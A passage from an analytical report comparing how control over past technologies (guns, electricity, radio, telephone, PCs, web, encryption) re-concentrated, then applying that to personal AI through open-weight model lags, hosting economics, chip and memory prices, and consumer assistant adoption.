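| Firearms | Spread | Spread | Reversed | Spread | Re-concentrated |
| Electricity generation | Spread | Reversed | Re-concentrated | Re-concentrated | Reversed |
| Radio broadcasting | Spread | Spread | Re-concentrated | Re-concentrated | Reversed |
| Personal computers and phones | Spread | Spread | Re-concentrated | Re-concentrated (phones) | Re-concentrated (phones) |
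| Early web | Spread | Spread | Re-concentrated | Re-concentrated | Spread |
| Encryption | Spread | Spread | Re-concentrated | Re-concentrated | Reversed |

Several marks are judgement calls. Radio's infrastructure here means the band of frequencies, and the personal computer's means the operating system. Gun-making moved from local workshops to factories, and 3D printers have begun to move some of it back. For electricity, permission means the right to sell power, because factories could always generate their own.

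The next table gives the main reason control narrowed and the time from when the capability first became available to when control had clearly narrowed.

| Case | Main cause | Period counted | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms (Japan) | Law, backed by force | Arrival of guns in 1543 to the 1610 ban on using them in village disputes | About 70 |
| Electricity generation | Economies of scale | Pearl Street in 1882 to utilities generating half of US power, around 1914 | About 30 |
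| Radio broadcasting (US) | Licensing, helped by shared programme costs | KDKA in 1920 to the two networks' dominance in 1931 | About 10 |
| Personal computers | Network effects | The Altair in 1975 to Microsoft's 90 percent share, around 1990 | About 15 |
| Early web | Economies of scale and early leads in links | CERN's free release in 1993 to 150 networks sending half of traffic in 2009 | About 15 |
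| Encryption | Network effects and convenience | PGP in 1991 to WhatsApp encrypting all messages in 2016 | About 25 |

These spans depend heavily on the starting date. Factories relied most on their own generators around 1904 and bought most of their power by 1919, so counting from 1904 gives 15 years at most. The iPhone's span is zero because Apple locked it from the start.

### Tools that work alone, and tools that people can copy

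A standalone tool seems to last where no shared service does the same job much better or more cheaply. The public still has rifles, desktop computers and encryption programs, all of which work without anyone else's equipment. Private generators also worked alone, but they lost ground to cheaper shared power stations. Similarly, village guns in Japan mattered less for defence once the lords provided security.

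Easy copying also made a capability hard to take back. AOL could not withdraw Gnutella, and the US government could not recall PGP, whereas the Japanese authorities could collect guns house by house after the defeat in 1945. But copying did not bring in many users, because programs like PGP were too hard for most people to use. Determined people could fall back on the copies, while everyone else waited for a company to make the technology easier to use.

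Encryption software is the only one of the six tools that clearly has both properties, so the cases can't show how much protection the two give together.

### Whether law caused concentration or confirmed it

Law mostly determined the outcome in Japan, but in electricity it mostly came after Insull had won the Chicago market. According to Neufeld (1987), American industry still generated most of its own electricity between 1905 and 1915, as state price regulation spread. In those years utilities widely adopted the demand charge, which bases part of a bill on the customer's peak use. Neufeld interprets it as a way to charge each customer as much as possible when large customers could install their own generating plants. Regulated utilities therefore still had to compete for factories.

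American radio falls in between. Entry depended on money before Congress passed the 1927 act, but non-profit stations suffered their steepest losses under the commission that the act created. In personal computers and the web, governments went to court only after one company was far ahead, and they did so to loosen its control. The US government failed to restrict encryption, but the British government got results from Apple once the company held the keys for millions of people.

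Laws seem to have concentrated control directly where officials could find the people they regulated. Registered guns and radio transmitters were easy to trace, but copied programs were not, so governments could not concentrate control over them until most people depended on a few suppliers.

### The tool usually stayed

Five of the six tools stayed in many hands, but in each of those five cases at least one other layer became more concentrated. Counting tools is therefore a poor way to detect re-concentration. In 1933, for example, American radio amateurs far outnumbered broadcasting stations, yet two networks dominated what the public heard.

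### Wu's cycle and the telephone

Columbia law professor Tim Wu has the best-known theory of how this happens. In *The Master Switch* (2010), he argued that information industries swing between open and closed, a pattern he calls the Cycle. He describes a path "from somebody's hobby to somebody's industry" that ends with one corporation or cartel in control (quoted in Aldrich, *Quote from The Master Switch by Tim Wu*). Inventors eventually break the industry open, and the process starts again.

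His main example is the American telephone. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, and for years the Bell company sold mainly to businesses and wealthy households. After its key patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market, many of them in small towns and farming areas that Bell had ignored. By 1907 they had 3.1 million telephones and Bell had 3 million. About half of American cities had at least two competing companies (Fischer, 2015, *Robert MacDougall, The people's network*). The rival networks often did not connect, so some offices needed two telephones.

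The historian Robert MacDougall writes in History News Network's *The Gilded Age Internet and the People's Telephone* (2008) that farm families sometimes strung the wire for these lines themselves, shared a line with neighbours and played music over it. After AT&T, Bell's parent company, regained control, it changed its billing and promoted rules of polite use that discouraged such calls.

In Wu's account, AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, closed the industry by buying up the independents with backing from the banker J. P. Morgan. In 1913 AT&T promised the government that it would limit its purchases and let independents use its long-distance lines. Wu thinks the government in effect approved a monopoly by accepting this promise, known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

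*Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, gives a more complicated account. Independent telephone companies still had 45 percent of telephones in 1913, and Bell bought far fewer lines in the next few years. Purchases picked up in 1917. By then most people who wanted a telephone had one, and many independents preferred to sell rather than compete for Bell's customers. The federal government ran the telephone system from August 1918 to August 1919. Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted a single network like the post office, and he approved 34 mergers of competing companies. A 1921 law then made further mergers easier. AT&T dominated the industry until the government broke it up in 1984.

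Independent companies reported that 97 or 98 percent of calls were local, which counts against Wu's other claim, that the independents lost because they had no long-distance network of their own. In Muncie, Indiana, a Bell customer could call New York, while an independent's customer could call towns 10 or 20 miles away, which was probably more useful to most people. The network effect was therefore strong within a town or region and weak across the country.

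MacDougall thinks the independents could have survived if national politics had gone differently. Fischer doubts it, because telephone systems in most other Western countries quickly became national monopolies. Canada was an exception. It had seven large regional systems, each with a monopoly or near-monopoly in its territory, according to Reason's *The Secret History of the Telephone Network*. These examples suggest that competition within a town was unlikely to last, but that one company did not have to own the whole national network.

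### Objections to the cycle

In *The Cycle that Wasn't*, Timothy B. Lee argues that industries have tended to become more open since the 1960s. Hollywood dropped its censorship code in 1968, regulators let a start-up called MCI sell long-distance calls, and cable gave the television networks competition. Lee argues that if Wu's Cycle were real, these industries should have closed again after 1980, and that Wu has trouble finding any that did. Lee is clearly right about the telephone, since a household with one local phone company in the late 1980s could later choose among cable, mobile and internet calling. American radio is a counterexample, because station ownership became much more concentrated after the 1996 deregulation. Search and phone apps have also become more concentrated than they looked when Wu's book appeared.

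The sociologist Paul Starr, reviewing Wu's book in The American Prospect, objects that Wu covers only the United States in the twentieth century and changes the meaning of "open" and "closed" from chapter to chapter. In the telephone industry, for example, Decherney and colleagues point out that after 1894 "open" meant rival companies serving the same town, while in 1984 it meant that other firms could offer long-distance calls and equipment to customers of a local network that was still a monopoly.

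Starr also disputes Wu's claim that an industry's structure determines freedom of expression. The early US Post Office was a monopoly that carried newspapers cheaply whatever their politics, and AT&T had to carry every customer's calls without discrimination. Starr's argument is stronger, though equal treatment by a monopoly still depends on a government willing to enforce it.

The most serious criticism of Wu is that he doesn't explain what drives the Cycle. Mueller's (2011) review, also titled *The Master Switch*, finds no systematic explanation in the book, only the ambitions and alliances of powerful men. Decherney and colleagues list several rival theories, some of which predict a different pattern. The economist George Stigler expected young industries to start with firms that make everything themselves and to split into specialists as the market grew. Cable television followed that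 pattern. Operators owned a stake in half of all cable channels in 1990 but in only 6 percent by 2009.

### Wu's reply

Wu answered some of this in a November 2010 exchange in *Fortune* magazine. Woolley (2010) had argued in *The puzzling pessimism of Tim Wu* that digital technology had broken the Cycle by making communication cheap and abundant. The two largest regional phone companies gained the right to sell long-distance calls in 1996, and by 2010 mobile phones and internet calling had wiped out half of that market's $109 billion in revenue. Woolley also presented Apple's app store as a victory for openness.

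In *The end of Internet history?* (2010), Wu replied that "the question remains open". He thought the internet might be different because its design separates the network from the services that run on it, venture capitalists fund challengers, and Americans had become more suspicious of size. But network effects and economies of scale remained, as did the advantage of businesses that are expensive to start and cheap to run, such as search engines. He also doubted that people who gain power would stop trying to keep it.

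So Wu did name causes, though they explain why industries close much better than why they reopen. Woolley was right about long-distance calls and wrong about phones, where Apple and Google now set terms for developers much as the phone companies once did. Wu's general worry held up better than his guess about who would take control. In his 2025 book, *The Age of Extraction*, he concludes that a handful of platforms took most of the new wealth from the internet (Wu, in *An Excerpt from The Age of Extraction*). Alleyne (2026), in *The Master Switch in 2026*, notes that Wu feared the telecommunications companies in 2010, but technology companies concentrated control instead.

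### What survives of the theory

Wu wrote about information industries, so firearms and electricity are not fair tests of his theory. In the other four cases, the technology ended up in fewer hands after an early open period, which is the strongest evidence for his view. But the speed of this change varied too much to fit a regular cycle, and the causes differed. American radio would probably have stayed more mixed under other licensing rules, while Microsoft gained its position without any licensing rule.

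The four cases don't support the idea that a whole industry closes, because knowledge and tools stayed widely spread in all of them. Reopening is also less dependable than Wu suggests. Congress and regulators chose to widen permission to use radio, and it took a government lawsuit to break up AT&T. Windows lost some of its power to the web, which is closer to Wu's account of new inventions reopening an industry, but Google then became dominant on the web.

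### Limits of the comparison

Including other countries would change the comparison. British radio had one legal broadcaster from 1922, so its permission layer never spread and could not re-concentrate. Adding Germany or India might change other rows. Because the table draws mainly on American history, it can't show how much the pattern depends on American law.

Fame also affects the choice of cases, because historians write more about technologies that people fought over than about ordinary consolidation. Many early car makers failed and left a few large ones, for example, but the public kept the capability, since drivers still own their cars and decide where to go. Winners also influence the record. Fischer reports that MacDougall devotes much of a chapter to Bell's efforts to manage its history.

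The six cases can support a hopeful or a gloomy history, depending on which layer is judged. In five of the six, the tool itself stayed in many hands, but in five of the six, distribution became concentrated again.

Printing, which is not one of the six cases, has stayed widespread, and this counts against the idea that narrowing is inevitable. Starr says that the history of book publishing does not fit the Cycle, and thousands of publishers still operate, although Amazon now sells a large share of their books. Governments did try to control printing, and England required licences for it until 1695.

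Viewers got television sets, but hardly any of them could ever broadcast. Wu acknowledges that television had no amateur phase. American regulators held back commercial television until 1941, and companies that already ran radio networks then dominated it. A technology can therefore be closed from the start, as the iPhone was.

Printing and television both fit the idea that shared systems matter, because a printer needs only a press and paper while a television station needs a scarce channel. But these are only two examples, and they are unusually clear.

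### Warning signs from the past

Market shares often changed too late to serve as a warning. In Education by Radio's *Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931), a college station that had been on the air since 1922 reported that it shared time with three others, that listeners five miles away could hardly receive it after seven in the evening, and that a government order had forced it to spend money it could hardly afford. It still had its licence, so a count of stations would not have shown these problems.

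In most cases the first sign was an offer that people or firms had good reason to accept. The checklist gives the first sign in each case, in date order. It adds the telephone and lists phones separately from computers.

| First sign | Where it appeared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler provides security and courts, so people have less need of their own weapons | Japan, late 1580s | A ban on using guns in village disputes in 1610 |
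| A shared service gives its best prices to large users who could supply themselves | US electricity, 1890s | Factories buying most of their power by 1919 |
| The largest firm buys its rivals | US telephones, 1907 | Government-backed mergers in 1918 and 1919 |
| Free licences run out, and newcomers must buy out an existing holder | US radio, by 1924 | The best frequencies going to network stations in 1928 |
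| Developers write for the leading system and skip the others | Personal computers, around 1990 | IBM giving up on attracting developers to its rival system in 1996 |
| People stop running their own servers because a hosting company does it better | The web, 2000s | Large providers setting the rules, and sometimes dropping customers |
| The maker decides which programs an owner can install | iPhone, 2007 | Commissions of up to 30 percent on app sales |
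| Most new users get a tool from a few companies that can change or withdraw it | Encryption, 2010s | Apple withdrawing encrypted backups in Britain in 2025 after a government order |

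## Personal AI: models, hardware and hosting

Factories gave up their generators and website owners gave up their servers when someone else did the work more cheaply. Personal AI, by contrast, started on companies' servers, and most people have only used the strongest models there. Forecasters disagree about whether much of that use will move to machines people own.

### Two readings of the PC comparison

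In January 2026 Michael Ahn, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, compared today's AI with the mainframe era and predicted a similar shift to personal devices. He expects companies to go on training the core models in data centres, while each person's device adapts them using files and habits that never leave it. Ahn thinks this would protect privacy and add variety. If every investment firm relied on the same central model, one flaw in it could move the whole market.

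In July, Boaz Barak, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, drew the opposite lesson from the same history on the blog Windows on Theory. Computers in the 1970s were getting smaller and cheaper, whereas AI improves mainly by using more computing power, data and electricity, so the best systems keep growing. But he thinks legislators and institutions can still choose to spread control, even if that is somewhat less efficient.

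The two forecasts are compatible, because Ahn describes everyday use and Barak describes the frontier. Someone could have a private assistant on a laptop while banks and governments use something far stronger. The PC comparison is weaker on cost. Microprocessors eventually gave small computers more calculation per dollar than mainframes, and people who used a shared computer from home had to connect over a slow phone line. With AI, the large machines are cheaper per user, and an ordinary internet connection is fast enough for text.

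### Downloading, running at home and renting

People who call a model "open" may mean that anyone can download its weights, that a person can run it at home, or that many companies will run it for a fee. A model often meets one of these definitions but not another. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, names Amazon Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, as the strongest American open-weight model. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters fill 550 gigabytes, and a top gaming card holds 32. Ordinary computer memory is slower and cheaper, but Pritchard (2026), in *RAM Prices in 2027*, puts the average US price of a 32-gigabyte kit at about $675. Ergo would need 18 kits, which would cost about $12,000 and would not fit in a normal PC.

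| Arrangement | What the user needs | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model at home | A computer with enough memory | Nobody, once the user has the file |
| Open-weight model on a host's server | An account with the host | The host, though another host can run the same weights |
| Closed model | An account with the developer or a reseller | The developer |

Renting an open-weight model therefore gives a user some of the protection of owning it. A customer who loses an account in a dispute with one host can use the same model through another, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

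### Why a shared server is cheaper

Suppose a computer with a good graphics card costs $4,000, lasts four years and uses 10 cents of electricity an hour when working. It costs $1,000 a year to own. If the owner uses it for AI one hour a day, each hour costs $2.74 for the machine and 10 cents for power, or $2.84 in total. If a host keeps the same machine busy 14 hours a day, each hour costs about 20 cents for the machine and 10 cents for power, or 30 cents in total. Samuel Insull's power stations had the same advantage from a high load factor.

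The host also saves by batching, or processing several people's requests at once. To produce each word, the processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. With ten requests waiting, it can fetch the parameters once and use them for all ten. Each user's hour then costs the host about 3 cents. If the host charges five times that to cover buildings, staff and profit, the user pays 15 cents for something that costs the home user $2.84.

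Someone who already owns the computer for games or work pays only for the extra electricity, 10 cents an hour, which is less than the host charges. This is the best economic argument for Ahn's forecast, since many new phones and laptops include processors designed for AI. Running an agent overnight would also spread the cost of a home machine over more hours. At 14 hours a day, the home cost including hardware falls to 30 cents, still twice the host's price because one person has few requests to batch. Either way, the owner can use only models that fit on the machine.

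### How far open-weight models lag

The lag between open-weight and closed models is the most closely watched sign of whether control is narrowing. Raschka measures it by taking an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, at 323, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

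Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 after 29 days without a better open-weight model. Any lag grows by a day each day between releases, which can look like re-concentration. Lags on the day of release are easier to compare. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo in 2026.

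Tests of particular skills tend to give longer lags. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

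| Skill tested | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, from photographs | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend, and a change of test can look like one. *How far behind are open models?* found lags about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, so switching from public to private tests would make the gap appear to widen suddenly.

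A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the latest jump was. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking skill that the UK institute had seen. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched models from before that jump. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

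Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that such jumps come in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new method and moves ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each era open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch the first closed model. Three eras are few for a trend. They also publish with SemiAnalysis, which sells a financial model of the leading laboratories. But if they are right about the cycle, the lag will look alarming at the start of every era.

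Evidence of re-concentration would be stronger if several open-weight developers in a row released models that were already more than a year behind on private tests. That measure would still miss models that laboratories don't release. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December, so all of these figures understate how far the public is behind the true frontier.

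### What a constant lag means

A lag that stays the same can still leave users of open models with a growing disadvantage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates a model by the longest software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two is

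2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage about 7 hours. If the closed models' task length doubled every two months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would be

2^(4.4 ÷ 2) = 2^2.2 ≈ 4.6

When the closed model reached 12 hours, the open one would then manage only 2.6, so its user would have to split a 12-hour job into about five pieces and check each one. How fast the frontier moves therefore matters as much as the lag. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was finding these capabilities harder to measure.

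Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is doubtful, because open models' developers learn partly by copying what the closed laboratories have already done.

The ratios compare the length of tasks, not their difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The disadvantage also depends on the job, since someone who only needs help with one-hour tasks loses nothing in either example.

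### Models that fit on one graphics card

Models that run on home hardware trail the best closed model by more than the leading open models do. In September 2026, by Mozilla's count, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The best model that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind. Most of the home user's disadvantage therefore comes from the size of the machine, and publishing more weights would not remove it.

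Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that consumer hardware lags by up to a year was for a single gaming card costing less than $2,500. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

If the single-card gap grew while the lag of the largest open models held steady, open AI would be moving from home computers to hosting companies. Ahn's forecast would then be failing even though anyone could still download the weights. But manufacturers release new gaming cards only every few years, and the gap may widen between releases because the cards' memory has not changed. A new version of the index could also change the gap in points even if the models stayed the same.

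### Who releases the weights

Home users and hosts depend on a few companies continuing to give their models away. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. If Chinese companies had stopped releasing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro and its Chinese rivals came out, the lag on December 3 would have been up to 177 days instead of 93. People would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the frontier.

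Companies have commercial reasons to stop releasing their models' weights. Hedlin reports that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise money because investors are wary of companies that give away the main part of their product. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, a model of about a trillion parameters from September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's service.

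Licences can also restrict how open models are used. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds open models, gives several examples. Hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Z.ai requires a security review of companies above $10 billion that use GLM-5.3. Google's early Gemma licences let Google restrict use remotely, though Gemma 4 has a permissive licence. Courts have not tested many of these terms. The revenue limits would hardly affect an individual running a model at home, but most individuals need a host, and the limits apply to hosts.

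The clearest warning sign would be two or three leading suppliers withholding their best models while still publishing smaller ones. A delay can look the same at first, because companies sometimes release open weights weeks after announcing them. One company's change of strategy is also weak evidence. According to Mozilla, a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, when observers were worrying about the number of American suppliers. Proposed legal restrictions on open weights would affect the same group of companies.

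### Who gets the paid use

By a widely repeated estimate, three providers handle 88 percent of business AI use. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) uses this figure to argue for open models. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, an AI developer that signed an open letter supporting open weights. Kostanyan credits the figure to a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The estimate covers only models that US enterprises reach through a programming interface for software in live use, so it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. It also predates the strongest open models of 2026.

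Within those limits, three firms with a combined 88 percent share give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,581, however the share is split among them. That is well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The picture is nearly the opposite on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to shop around. The ranking also counts tokens, the words and parts of words that models read and write, so a cheap model can rank high even if customers spend little on it.

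Suppose a firm sends 80 million tokens to an open model at 50 cents a million and 20 million to a closed one at $10 a million. It spends $40 on the open model and $200 on the closed one, so the open model has 80 percent of the tokens but 17 percent of the spending. If the open model halved its price and usage stayed the same, its share of spending would fall, which could be mistaken for re-concentration. A better sign of re-concentration would be the largest providers gaining share of both tokens and spending for a year or more.

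Developers who use open models face obstacles besides price. In a survey for Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, but they put open models into live products less often. The most common complaint, from 27 percent, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Only 17 percent complained that the models performed badly.

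Hosts have gained from this. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled in late March. The Fireworks figure is several months newer, so the comparison favors Fireworks. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. A router or a host could become a chokepoint if most developers came to rely on it, but for now they can get the same open-weight models from many companies.

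### Who owns the chips

Hosts and closed laboratories use much of the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers the main chip manufacturers but not every owner, and it converts different chips into a common unit that reflects their top speed more than their usefulness.

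The companies that use AI chips often do not own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Together the five laboratories used about 6.1 million, roughly two fifths of the 15 million or so that manufacturers had sold by early 2026. The rest go to other customers and other uses, including hosting open models.

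The five owners' share could therefore rise while access widened, if they rented more capacity to small hosts, as Insull's stations brought electricity to people who had never had a generator. A rise would be more worrying if owners began refusing open-model hosts, charging them more than the owners' own laboratories pay, or reserving new chips for a few large tenants. During a general shortage, long queues for chips could look like refusal. Comparing the prices and waiting times of hosts and laboratories would help to distinguish refusal from shortage.

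### Where the profit goes

Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT, argues that model developers will find it hard to keep the profits from AI because their models are hard to protect, a condition economists call weak appropriability. Rivals can study a model's answers and train on them, so a lead does not last. Profit then goes to whoever controls the scarce things people need to use the technology, such as chips, computing capacity, private data and customer relationships.

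Catalini's main example is railways. He cites an estimate that American railways earned their owners an annual return of 3.5 percent in 1890, while the return to society was 48 percent. Much of the gain went to landowners, manufacturers and shippers. He expects scarce chips to give their owners less power than it seems, because a hardware shortage is visible and high prices attract new factories.

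The developers have done well so far. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Catalini's theory allows for this, because laboratories can charge a premium while they keep a lead, and even a small lead is worth a lot in fields like cybersecurity. He also warns that strict regulation could protect them from competition even though the technology does not. His theory would be in doubt if open models matched the closed ones for a year or two and the closed laboratories still kept their prices and customers.

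Memory chips fit the theory best. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, analysts at Counterpoint found that revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier.

*Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, estimates that memory and storage chips will take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when total spending is forecast to rise by half. On those forecasts, spending on everything else would fall by about 9 percent in 2027. A handful of companies, led by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM.

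The retail price of memory is the useful measure for home AI. The $675 kit cost roughly $100 in mid-2025. Hosts pay more too, but the increase hurts home users most because their memory is idle most of the day. Spread over four years, a $675 kit costs 46 cents an hour for someone who uses it one hour a day, and about 3 cents an hour for a host that uses it 14 hours a day.

Catalini's argument implies that high prices will eventually bring more supply, but not soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that the industry expects leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 percent less DRAM over the next two or three quarters. The quarterly forecasts for 2027 in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a further price rise of 8 to 31 percent. Pritchard reports that TrendForce expects contract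 prices to fall in 2028. If they do, and home computers with enough memory for good models become affordable again, today's prices will have reflected a temporary shortage. If only data centres get cheaper memory, the cost of running a model at home will have become a lasting barrier.

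## Personal AI: assistants, stored memory and access to other services

As long as memory chips stay expensive, few people will run a strong model at home. Most people get personal AI through an account with one of a few companies. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Meta's newer agent, Muse, is much smaller. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

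These counts are not directly comparable, because ChatGPT's is weekly and Gemini's is monthly. Someone who opens Gemini once in October counts in Google's monthly figure but would count in only one of that month's weekly figures, so ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than 1.2 to 1. *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users and Gemini had 650 million monthly users. Each has since grown by about half, so the lead does not seem to be growing.

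### What the new agents do

Three large companies introduced always-on agents within about six weeks: Muse on September 8, Dots at the end of September, and a preview of Anthropic's Claude Duet on October 21 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*).

Each Dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser and can use over 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's own password manager or the independent 1Password. American subscribers can also approve purchases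 inside ChatGPT. Meta's Muse can also reach its users' email, logins and calendars, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

Dots first came with a $100-a-month plan. OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan after it began sending some tasks to cheaper models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Forlini also relays a report that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. The $20 price may therefore be below cost, which would fit Farrell and Klemperer's account of firms that compete hard for early customers and profit from them later. But computing costs are also falling, which alone could explain the lower price.

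Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more per user than the company's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). The fee would give Meta a reason to steer Muse towards shops that pay it, and a user who asked for the cheapest kettle could not easily tell if that had happened.

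### Network effects are weak so far

Unlike a messaging app, an assistant that books dentist appointments doesn't become more useful when the user's neighbours have the same one. A direct network effect might still appear if assistants start arranging things with one another and work better with assistants of the same brand.

Two indirect effects are more plausible today. Software companies connect their apps to the most popular assistants first, as developers once wrote for Windows first. A provider with more users also sees more failed tasks and can learn from them, as Google learned from clicks. The size of this second effect is unclear because rivals can also learn from a leading model's answers.

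Obstacles to switching are easier to find. An assistant typically saves short notes about a user, along with past conversations. When the user asks something, the system picks out the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The notes build up with use, so it is harder to switch assistants after two years than after two weeks.

Suppose a user needs five hours to teach a new assistant their habits and one hour to reconnect email, calendar and shops. If they value their time at $20 an hour, switching costs $120, and moving to a rival that is $5 a month cheaper takes two years to pay off. If they can copy the old assistant's notes to the new one, switching costs $20 and pays off in four months.

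Copying stored memories between assistants has become easy. In March 2026 Anthropic and Google both promoted ways to import memories from a rival. The user asks the old assistant to write out everything it has stored, then pastes the answer into the new one. This works because the notes are ordinary text that any model can read. The method depends on the old assistant giving a full answer, and it doesn't move logins or permissions. European data protection law helps only in part, because regulators interpret the right to data portability as covering what people provided but not what a company inferred about them.

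Some new features would be harder to move to another assistant. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give each Dot its own email address. If a user's landlord and accountant write to that address, the user will have to give them a new one after leaving OpenAI. People who store their passwords in ChatGPT instead of a separate service like 1Password also have to move them when they change assistants.

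### How many people use several assistants

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, reported in late 2025 that fewer than one in ten weekly ChatGPT users also visited another leading assistant. In March 2026 it reported that about a fifth of weekly ChatGPT users on the web also used Gemini. The two figures may be based on different methods, so they are weak evidence of a rise. Most people still seem to use one assistant at a time.

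Users can leave quickly when they have a reason. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI made an agreement with the US Defense Department that angered many users. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app nearly four times as often the next day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. ChatGPT still continued to grow, and some people who removed the app may have kept their accounts.

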